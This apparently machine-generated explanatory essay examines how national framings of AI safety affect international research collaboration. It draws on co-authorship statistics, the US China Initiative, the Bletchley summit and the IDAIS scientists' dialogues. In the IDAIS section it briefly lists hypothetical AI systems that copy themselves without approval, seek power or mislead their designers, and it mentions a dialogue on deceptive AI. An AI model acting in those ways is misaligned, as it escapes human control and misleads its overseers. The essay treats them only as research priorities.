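# International collaboration on AI safety research: how national framing affects who takes part

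## What counts as collaboration, and how framing can affect it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, deliberate misuse, or loss of human control over systems that act on their own. A few countries, above all the United States, produce most of it. Some of the governments and companies that fund it present AI safety as a problem every country shares, while others present it as part of staying ahead of a rival or defending the nation. A *framing* is the stated account of why safety matters and whom it serves. It is hard to establish whether framing changes who takes part, because the governments that choose the framing also set visa rules, award grants and decide who may buy advanced chips, all of which can affect participation too.

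The core of AI safety research is fairly settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba and Huawei. It divides the work into four areas: assessing risk, which includes testing what a system can do and how it might fail; building systems that are secure and reliable; keeping control of them in use; and preparing society for the failures and misuse that still occur.

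The boundaries of AI safety are less settled, and where they are drawn affects any count of participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which include effects on jobs and human autonomy. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classifies research papers by field, uses the narrower definition that prevails in AI companies' safety frameworks, covering work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Under this definition, most studies of racial bias in language models are classified as AI ethics, a result the paper acknowledges is "partly true by construction". If researchers outside the leading countries work more often on discrimination, privacy or the failings of AI in their own languages, a narrow definition leaves them out of the count whether or not framing discourages them from taking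 part.

### Coordination, collaboration, cooperation

Scholars use the words *coordination*, *collaboration* and *cooperation* loosely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines coordination as acknowledging shared views or agreeing on common goals, which each party then pursues separately. It defines collaboration as pursuing a shared goal jointly, and uses cooperation to cover both.

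Their example of coordination is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in which ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative affirmed a "shared intent" to guide AI towards good uses. Signing the statement did not itself lead to a joint project. For collaboration, they point to the UK and US AI safety institutes, which are state-backed bodies that test advanced models. The two institutes examined an Anthropic model together before its release in October 2024.

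That test also shows that partners in a joint project can do much of their work separately. The two teams ran "separate but complementary tests" in four domains, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute. In cybersecurity, the American team used 40 public challenges and the British team used 47, including 32 private ones of its own. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. The number of joint exercises is therefore a poor measure of how much the partners let each other see.

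The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records that leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of "international coordination and collaboration" the day before the ministers signed. In these three cases, 27 countries joined a vague statement of intent, ten joined a pledge on safety science, and two close allies took part in the hands-on test. Three cases don't establish a general pattern, but they are a reason to ask what kind of cooperation someone means before calling it wide or narrow.

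### Three framings

The shared-risk framing presents AI accidents and misuse as threats to all countries, and therefore as a common research problem. Its best-known statement is in the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023): "Many risks arising from AI are inherently international in nature". The declaration lists 28 countries, including China, and the EU.

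In the national-lead framing, AI is safest if one country or alliance stays ahead of its rivals. The nearest thing to an official statement of this view is the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Asia Times quoted its opening: "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." The reasons given there are economic and military, so the claim that winning makes AI *safer* needs a separate argument. But the plan does include safety research as part of the race. The text archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends a programme on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness, because the United States could then make fuller use of AI in defence.

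The security framing treats AI safety as part of national security, with foreign models and actors among the threats. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced a new name and mandate for the former US AI Safety Institute. It lists assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" among the institute's tasks, including searching for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.

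In practice the last two framings overlap. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, reads the plan as making AI dominance the foundation of American national security. Large AI companies also help choose the terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how thoroughly they adopted national security language in their submissions to the White House on the plan.

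The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying when he announced the British institute's new name that its work "won't change". In an opinion piece on the American renaming, by contrast, Carvao (2025) took the new name as a sign of a deeper shift in priorities. Neither claim can be checked from the wording alone, so it is necessary to look for ways a framing could affect researchers' work.

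### Routes from framing to participation

Framing affects collaboration most visibly through law. A government that regards a rival's AI as a threat may restrict dealings with that rival's institutions, or apply research-security rules, which aim to stop foreign states from gaining sensitive knowledge through academic work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, an academic with a partner in a rival country typically already has to consider whether the findings could be misused, look into the partner's military links, check names against sanctions lists, and consult the US Commerce Control List, which covers export-controlled items such as encryption software. If law is what keeps people out, joint papers should fall after a rule takes effect, and fall more with listed institutions than with unlisted universities in the same country.

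National framing can also affect who receives funding, though less visibly. A grant call may admit only residents or citizens of one country, and this condition is easy to justify when a programme's purpose is national advantage. The Action Plan, for example, proposes a hackathon to draw the "best and brightest from U.S. academia" into testing AI systems. Where such a condition applies, it would likely appear in the text of the call, and foreign researchers would likely be missing from the funded projects but still co-author work funded from other sources.

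Conferences matter because most computer science careers are made there. If an organiser refuses submissions from certain institutions, their participation should drop at that venue from that deadline, but not at other venues that cover the same subjects. Conference rules that have no national purpose can also exclude people. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) asks conferences to stop requiring attendance for publication, since researchers from poorer countries face costly and complicated visa and travel arrangements.

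Access to models and computing power determines which questions a researcher can study. Few outsiders see a model before its release, and in the 2024 test they were the institutes of two allied governments. The Action Plan's proposals on computing power likewise rely on a national programme for American researchers. If framing affects participation through access, people outside the alliance would still publish, but mostly on models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and on experiments that a small university can afford.

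Career risk can discourage collaboration even when no rule forbids it. A doctoral student may turn down a lawful project because she expects trouble with a future visa, security clearance or job application. If this is happening, collaboration should fall even with permitted partners and on harmless topics, and fall most among people with the most to lose. Publication records cannot show this well because they omit declined invitations. Interviews and surveys can, though people who fear for their careers may also be wary of answering questions.

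Framing can also affect legitimacy, meaning whether a researcher's own government and peers regard the work as proper. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes US Vice President JD Vance warning European allies against "partnering with such regimes". The warning didn't ban anything, but a European university might still decide against such partnerships because of it. The same could happen in a rival country if its officials came to see safety as a pretext for holding them back. Experts invited from that country would stay away or attend only in a private capacity. Some would continue the same research but call it reliability or security, so the count of "safety" papers would fall even though the work continued.

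Wording could affect collaboration by itself through career risk and legitimacy, but these are the hardest routes to measure. In the other routes, framing and rules tend to arrive together. For example, the American export controls on advanced chips, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as explicitly designed to safeguard a US advantage in AI, combine an argument for a national lead with a legal barrier. The most useful way to separate the two effects is probably to compare safety papers with other machine-learning papers by researchers in the same two countries. Sanctions, visas and distance affect both, so if safety collaboration falls further than the rest, the difference has a cause specific to safety. That cause could be how safety is framed, or it could be that safety research depends more on models that companies keep to themselves.

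### Other reasons for a low foreign share

Suppose researchers in some country write 3% of the world's AI safety papers. If they also write 3% of all machine-learning papers in the same venues, they are not underrepresented in safety relative to machine learning as a whole. If they write 10% of the machine-learning papers, they are underrepresented in safety, but several ordinary causes could explain the gap.

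The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the usual measures of research output rely on leading English-language journals and conferences, so work in other languages may go uncounted. It adds that visa restrictions and costs often keep qualified researchers, particularly from low- and middle-income countries, away from major conferences and expensive journals. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), an interview study of a neighbouring field, suggests similar problems with language and travel. It also warns of partnerships in which the poorer side supplies data and local contacts while the richer side controls publication and credit. This part of the study is conjecture, since most participants were from the Global North, although 15 of the 38 projects were in the Global South.

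Salaries have a similar effect. A Nigerian researcher who takes a job in London is counted as a British author in most datasets, and the 2025 report describes the US, Britain, China and other European countries as rapidly increasing their recruitment of AI talent. Distance and time zones make joint work tedious. The leading AI companies, which hold the models that much safety research needs, have their main offices in a few cities. Visa refusals are hard to classify in this analysis, since they may be routine bureaucracy or may follow from a security framing.

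*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares three decades of collaboration and citation links between countries with what chance would produce. The United States and China have long diverged on both measures, while Britain and Germany have drawn closer only to the US, and developing countries only to China. A framing adopted in 2023 or 2025 cannot be the whole cause of a pattern that old, although it may have deepened it. The result also depends on how collaboration is measured. Bucknall and colleagues report that, in absolute numbers, the United States and China collaborate more than any other pair of countries. Both findings can be true because two very large research communities would produce many joint papers even if they collaborated less than chance would predict.

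### Whether wide participation is worth having

The argument for international collaboration begins with risks that cross borders. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of models with downloadable weights, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Once such a model is released, it spreads irreversibly and its safeguards can be removed fairly easily, wherever it was developed, so a safety method known in only one country does little to reduce the risk.

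Researchers in one country can also miss problems that people elsewhere would notice. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes safety filters designed in English and deployed among people who mix Hindi or Arabic with English in a single sentence, and who talk about religion, migration and local politics in ways that standard tests rarely cover. People who speak this way are better placed to find the filters' failures. The ministers at Seoul accepted this in principle when they called for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity.

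I think trust is the strongest reason to involve rivals in particular. If two governments are ever to limit what they do with AI, each will need *verification*, meaning methods for confirming a claim about a system or its hardware without trusting whoever makes the claim. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a method is more likely to be used if both sides helped develop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that collaborative safety research might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail, and would make it more likely that whoever first deploys a superhuman system knows how to align it (make it do what its operators intend).

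However, countries may worry that collaboration will help a rival. Safety research often makes AI more useful as well as safer, an effect known as *capability spillover*. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This improved both behaviour and performance. A country that believes it is ahead has reason not to share such gains, and this is one of four dangers that Bucknall and colleagues weigh for joint projects. The Singapore contributors reply that managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. This is the judgement of people who had come to a meeting on cooperation rather than a measurement, and their exception could be large.

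The United States shared safety technology with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to two conditions: both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Only some AI safety work meets the second condition.

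However, this worry is little reason to exclude researchers in Kenya or Brazil, whose governments are not competing to build the most advanced AI, unless one fears that results would leak to a rival. It also applies almost as much to open publication as to joint work, since a rival can read a paper it did not help write. A joint project can give the rival things the paper leaves out, such as practical know-how, time on the partner's machines, or a look at an unreleased model. Anyone who objects to joint work but accepts published safety research must therefore be objecting to these extras, which a project can often do without.

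## Co-authorship and research-security rules before 2023

Researchers had been writing AI papers with colleagues abroad for decades before governments held the first AI safety summit in 2023. Those papers are the best baseline for judging what changed afterwards. From 2018, the US government tried to restrict scientific ties for national security reasons, investigating hundreds of scientists over undisclosed foreign links, mostly to China. Researchers have since measured what happened to the work of people with such links.

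### How a paper gets its country

Co-authorship studies usually classify authors by where they work, so a paper counts as international when its authors' institutions are in different countries. *Internationalizing AI* (Tang, Li and Ma, 2021) covers 1,294,644 multi-author AI publications from 1950 to 2019 and assigns each one to every country where an author's institution is located. By this rule, 202,799 of them (15.7%) were international. Papers written together by an Iranian and a Canadian at a university in Toronto would not count as international unless one of them took a job abroad.

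Studies also need a rule for counting papers from three or more countries. Bucknall and colleagues count such a paper once for each foreign country, so their shares for American researchers' partners overlap. In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) sort papers into seven groups, such as "only China and the US" or "the US with countries other than China". On a strict reading of their definitions, a paper from Beijing, Boston and London fits none of them.

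In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measure both the share of papers that are international and the proportion of each paper's author pairs that cross a border. A paper with *n* authors has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The second measure captures how mixed a team is, but it also falls as teams grow. If exactly one author is foreign, the proportion is 2/*n*, which is 67% for a team of three and 40% for a team of five.

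All these methods miss cooperation that leaves no joint paper, such as reviews, laboratory visits and abandoned projects. Databases also merge different people who share a name, especially a Chinese one. Li and colleagues found a single "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications in OpenAlex, the open database they used.

### Joint papers up to 2022

Raw counts favour large countries. In 2021 France wrote 198 joint AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but the 52 made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and the 198 about 5% of Italy's. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, which uses 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, corrects for this by comparison with chance. For each year its authors generated 500 random networks in which every country keeps, on average, its number of partner countries and its total of joint papers, while the partners themselves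 are shuffled. They then calculated, for each pair of countries,

*z* = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks.

A pair of countries with *z* above 2 collaborates clearly more than expected from its size. Averaged over 2017 to 2021, the United States had 46 such partners on several continents. China had 17, mostly neighbours or places with long-standing ties to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China were not significant partners of each other. Their joint papers were still increasing when the data ended, but the number expected by chance was rising faster.

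The authors also followed how each country's joint papers and citations with the two powers moved, relative to chance, between 2000 and 2021. The main results for the 30 most productive countries were these:

| Direction of change, 2000–2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the US, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
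| Closer to China, further from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

These placements show how each country's collaboration changed and give little indication of where it ended up. India moved away from the United States but still wrote significantly more papers with it than chance predicts. Some placements also depend on the statistical model. In an alternative version, Australia moved closer to both the United States and China, and Russia moved away from the United States. The divergence between the United States and China, however, appeared in every version tested.

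Research ties did not simply follow military alliances. Poland and South Korea are American allies, yet both moved towards China and away from the United States. The United States and China also began to diverge well before the investigations of 2018.

Li and colleagues extend the measurements to mid-2024, using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences in five subfields. The share of papers with authors in more than one country kept growing in computer vision, reaching 40.1% in 2020–2024. In natural language processing it rose from 11.2% to 30.8% over the whole period. At general AI conferences it peaked at 36.3% in 2015–2019, and in machine learning it fell sharply after that period. When collaboration is measured by pairs of authors, it peaked earlier in most subfields, in 2010–2014, and then declined.

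Larger teams could account for much of that earlier decline. At general AI conferences the average paper had 2.5 authors in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024, which lowers the pair measure even if every team still has one foreign member. Team size cannot explain the decline in machine learning, where both measures fell and the share of cross-border pairs dropped to 5.0%. Li and colleagues suspect worsening US–China relations. They point out that US–China work made up only about 8% of international collaboration in machine learning in 2020–2024, against 12.4% across the five subfields. But this compares subfields within one period, so it doesn't show that US–China work in machine learning had declined.

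Missing addresses may be a better explanation. The study's tables give no first-author institution for several famous papers, including those on PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, and BERT, a language model. The share of machine-learning papers with company authors also appeared to collapse in the same years, to 11.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that companies had moved research in-house, but they count any paper with at least one company author, so in-house work should have raised the figure. If the database had lost many authors' addresses, both international and company papers would seem to disappear. Much AI safety research appears at machine-learning conferences, so it would be unwise to treat the fall in international papers as evidence that safety researchers had stopped working across borders.

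Other counts suggest that US–China collaboration levelled off around 2019 to 2021. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years, told The Wire China that the two countries' AI partnership peaked in 2019. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, which Li and colleagues cite, found that joint AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The sources disagree on whether collaboration had begun to fall by 2021, possibly because they use different databases. The pandemic had also closed borders and moved conferences online by then.

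The evidence on AI safety itself is thinner. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-authored safety papers with Americans. It kept that position through 2022, where their figures stop because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. Most American safety papers had no foreign author. In AI research as a whole, the US–China pair had written the most joint papers since 2008, according to *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, about nine years before China became the Americans' main partner in safety. But the safety field was small, and a few active groups could have changed the ranking. China kept first place throughout the American investigations, so a complete collapse in collaboration is unlikely. Collaboration may still have slowed, because a ranking can stay the same while every partner's share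 falls.

### The research-security turn

Advocates of American science have long appealed to national goals. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, points out that since 1945, when Vannevar Bush argued for a federally funded research system, the system's advocates have promised Congress economic, medical and military success. According to *‘All things are in flux’*, a study of China's place in world science, the view of China as a threat to American primacy, including in technology, spread in the United States from the mid-2010s. In 2018 prosecutors and funding agencies began to act on this view.

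That autumn Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Department of Justice programme against economic espionage. He said the threat extended beyond defence and intelligence targets to "universities and research institutions". *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in practice the programme mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin for disclosure failures, above all for leaving ties to Chinese institutions off federal grant applications. The programme openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen.

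The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran its own investigations. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities asking them to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the disclosed cases covered 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned resources or activities in China, according to Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

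There was a reasonable case for disclosure rules, because a funder that doesn't know about a scientist's second laboratory cannot tell whether someone else has already paid for the same work, or who will own the results. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty in 2020 to making false statements after hiding his Chinese ties while using NIH grants. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to federal authorities about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. There was also espionage. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of conspiring to steal trade secrets from American aviation companies. Xu targeted companies with secrets to protect, whereas the charges against Zheng and Lieber concerned what they had told the government.

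Other prosecutions failed. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped all charges. Thorp, who edits the *Science* journals, judged that the programme had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. The Department of Justice ended it on 23 February 2022, although *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* notes that the department also broadened its strategy to cover threats from other states. *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, who became director of the NIH in 2023, as acknowledging that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

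Some scientists in China saw the policy as a pretext. In *International exchange and collaboration in science*, an editorial in a Chinese journal, Poo (2019) attributed it to the trade conflict and American fears of losing supremacy, and wrote that the US government was targeting Chinese-origin researchers "under the disguise of national security" on the basis of a few isolated cases. Many American scientists were also uneasy, and 59 US scientific organisations sent government leaders a joint statement on the matter in September 2019.

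Visa rules tightened over the same years. In 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation to one-year visas. A presidential proclamation in May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government believed supported China's strategy of using civilian research for military purposes. Such limits can affect a large part of the American science and engineering workforce. Xie and colleagues calculate that students from China on temporary visas earned 17% of US doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and that about 87% of Chinese graduates have stayed to work in the country. Co-authorship data cannot show how many papers students would have written if they had been able to come.

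The new restrictions also affected peer review. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to listed organisations. IEEE, a US-based engineering society that publishes many of the main computing journals, then told its editors that Huawei employees could not review or edit papers. It feared that sending them unpublished manuscripts might break export rules. Huawei employees could still submit papers. Chinese scientists protested, and Zhang Haixia of Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. Within days the Commerce Department clarified how its rules applied to publishing, and IEEE lifted the restriction in early June.

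The law had therefore not required the exclusion. The organisation was unsure of the rule and had chosen the cautious reading, as the machine-learning conference NeurIPS would in 2026 with a different set of US restrictions. An American publisher risks far more by breaking sanctions law than by offending some of its reviewers, so a vague rule is likely to exclude more people than its drafters intended.

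### What happened to the scientists

The strongest evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who studied life scientists leading research at American institutions. They compared 35,140 who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries in those years and had no Chinese co-authors up to 2018. They measured how much each group's output changed from 2015–2018 to 2019–2021, then subtracted one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally and of lasting differences between them. Those differences were considerable, since the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about twice as many papers a year (5.9 against 3.0 in PubMed, the main biomedical database).

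Relative to the comparison group, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer PubMed papers after 2018, and citations to their papers fell by 10.1%. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers were weaker or whether other scientists had become reluctant to cite them. The affected scientists did not make up for lost Chinese projects by working more with other countries. The losses appeared at most universities and were no larger at those where the press had reported investigations, so the decline extended well beyond the people under investigation.

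The pandemic seems unlikely to explain the decline, even though China's restrictions were so strict. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic began, and leaving out papers on COVID-19 made no difference. The decline was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on Chinese partners. Where the share of US–China papers was four percentage points higher, the loss of citations was 6.0 points greater.

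Twelve interviews with scientists help explain the numbers. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had to nearly shut down the laboratory. Most of the others could legally keep working with China but hesitated to, because a reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny and consulting their universities about changing rules took time. Some had relied on equipment in China, or on Chinese partners to send them good students. The few who reported little effect were not of Chinese heritage.

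Jia and colleagues found no sign that scientists with Chinese partners were falling behind before the investigations. If hostile talk had been enough to disrupt their work, the decline should have started in the mid-2010s, as the view of China as a threat spread. But talk and enforcement both intensified in 2018, along with visa limits and a trade dispute, so the 10% loss is best read as the effect of everything that affected scientists with Chinese ties at that time, including the NIH letter.

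Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. They did this on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group set up in response to Chen's arrest. Of the researchers surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

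These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists in general. The researchers had no complete list to sample from at random, and they warn that the results would exaggerate the harm because of who chose to respond and because respondents wanted to give acceptable answers. The survey also had no comparison group of other scientists and no round before 2018. It is more useful on motives. Of the 445 respondents who meant to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

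One survey question comes close to measuring the effect of framing. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67% of respondents cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Only 38% cited US officials' frequent attacks on the Chinese government or its policies. Official rhetoric about China therefore mattered less to most respondents than the prospect of being investigated, though it may have done indirect damage if it contributed to the hostility many of them feared.

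Xie and colleagues used the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to estimate how many Chinese-origin scientists moved back from the United States to China each year. By 2018, the annual number of junior scientists returning was already four to five times its level in 2005–2010, and for experienced scientists it was three to four times. By 2021 it had reached five to six times that level outside the life sciences. Chinese salaries and research budgets were attracting scientists before the China Initiative, so the Initiative can explain at most the later acceleration. The number who left remained very small relative to the number who stayed. Those who left included Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at UCLA and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. Any paper he writes with former colleagues in California now counts as US–China collaboration, so departures like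 his can increase the number of joint publications even as conditions for collaboration worsen.

### From the life sciences to AI safety

Neither study measured AI safety researchers separately, so the 10% figure should not be applied to them. Medical researchers depend on the NIH for money and often on a partner's samples or machines, so losing either can stop a project. AI safety researchers more often need computing power and access to models, and companies or private donors fund some of their work. Researchers without federal grants do not risk making errors on federal grant forms. A project that needs only two laptops and a model with downloadable weights is also easier to continue during a political dispute.

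Other findings suggest that AI researchers were at least as exposed. The damage in the life sciences was greatest in the fields with the most US–China papers, and in AI the two countries are each other's largest partners. In the survey, engineers and computer scientists were much more likely than others to consider avoiding federal grants. That difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues accounted for how afraid respondents were, so it seems to come from greater fear in those fields. Governments also regard AI as strategic, unlike life-science fields such as rheumatology.

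Later, anecdotal accounts from computer scientists are consistent with this. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China in 2026 that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find. Ren also said he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, which the publication data contradict. He may be describing new projects among people he knows, while the data include papers from partnerships that began years earlier.

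The effect probably runs in the same direction in AI safety, though its size may differ. Fear of investigation discouraged people whom no one had accused from doing lawful work, and nothing about that is specific to medicine. Before 2023, however, this pressure applied to research with China in general. A joint paper on making models more reliable carried much the same risk for its authors as one on making them more powerful, because investigators looked at foreign ties and paid little attention to the purpose of the research.

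## The Bletchley summit and the scientists' dialogues, from 2023

In 2023 the British government and a group of senior scientists began to argue that AI safety should be an exception to the growing separation between Chinese and Western research, because an AI system that escaped human control or helped someone build a weapon would endanger both sides. They made the case at an official summit at Bletchley Park in England and at private meetings, some of them before the summit.

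### The Geneva talks

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts from different countries *Track II dialogues*. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that two such meetings on AI had taken place in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened them. According to one negotiator, the White House and British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings.

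Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. These absent companies, most of them Chinese, would have to apply any agreed standard.

The participants discussed AI's risks, possible areas of technical cooperation and ways to encourage investment in safety research. Some of their policy proposals contributed to discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British summit in November. They also planned further talks on aligning AI systems with the laws and values "of each society", wording that allowed for different answers in China and the United States.

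Salman Shaikh, the group's chief executive, hoped that recognising shared vulnerabilities would lead to joint scientific work and eventually to global safety standards. One participant argued that if these companies and institutions agreed, others would be easier to persuade. The three Western companies declined to comment on their part in the talks.

### The summit and its declaration

Britain held the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments represented included those of the United States, China and the larger European countries, as well as Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The UK government (2023) announced an agreement among "leading AI nations", naming the United States and China together.

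British politicians had disagreed about inviting China. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October, saying that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Truss's objection to China's intentions and Sunak's argument about its capabilities could both be right, since a government that people distrust may also be one whose AI accidents would affect them.

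The declaration focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do similar harm. The main dangers it describes are deliberate misuse and models that do not do what humans intend. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

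In the text published by the UK government, the signatories also resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Such a network could involve collaboration, whereas most of the other commitments amount to coordination, since each country would write its own policies to suit its "national circumstances". The text uses the qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" a total of five times.

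The declaration has no budget and no binding duties, and it does not mention military AI. Leaving out military uses probably made it easier for the United States and China to accept the same text, but it set aside some of the uses that divide them most. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noted that the text stops short of mentioning AI takeover or human extinction. The commenter gave the wording "maybe B+" and was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries involved.

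New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. The declaration did not specify who would fund the research network or who could belong to it. The network of safety institutes that governments founded after the Seoul summit had far fewer members than the declaration had signatories.

### Five dialogues between scientists

The day before the summit, scientists from China, North America and Europe issued their own statement from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the meeting. Bengio and Yao are both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum supports the dialogues and takes no money from AI companies, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page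 published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

Each meeting produced a joint statement:

| Dialogue | Main subject | Research the scientists asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks from advanced AI | A global network of safety institutions; one third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross | Tests for the red lines; visiting-researcher programmes; again, one third of budgets |
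| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Verification methods developed by international teams; global funds to pay for them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Systems that are safe by design; red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups | National capacity to test for dangerous abilities; ways to keep dangerous biology out of training data |

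In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre, the scientists at Oxford called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. That research would have to show that advanced systems follow their designers' intentions, withstand attackers and cope with rare failures.

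The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists five things no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these. Because red lines are of little use unless people can tell whether a system might cross them, the scientists asked for evaluation methods before the danger became real. They wanted developers to be responsible for showing that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

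More people from Chinese companies signed in Beijing. They included Zhang Peng, who runs the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which had stayed away from Geneva five months earlier. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented their red lines on the second day to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai.

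The Venice meeting dealt most directly with national framing. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists asked states to treat safety research as an area of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over capabilities. Governments would have to keep the two apart, which is difficult because safety research can also advance capabilities.

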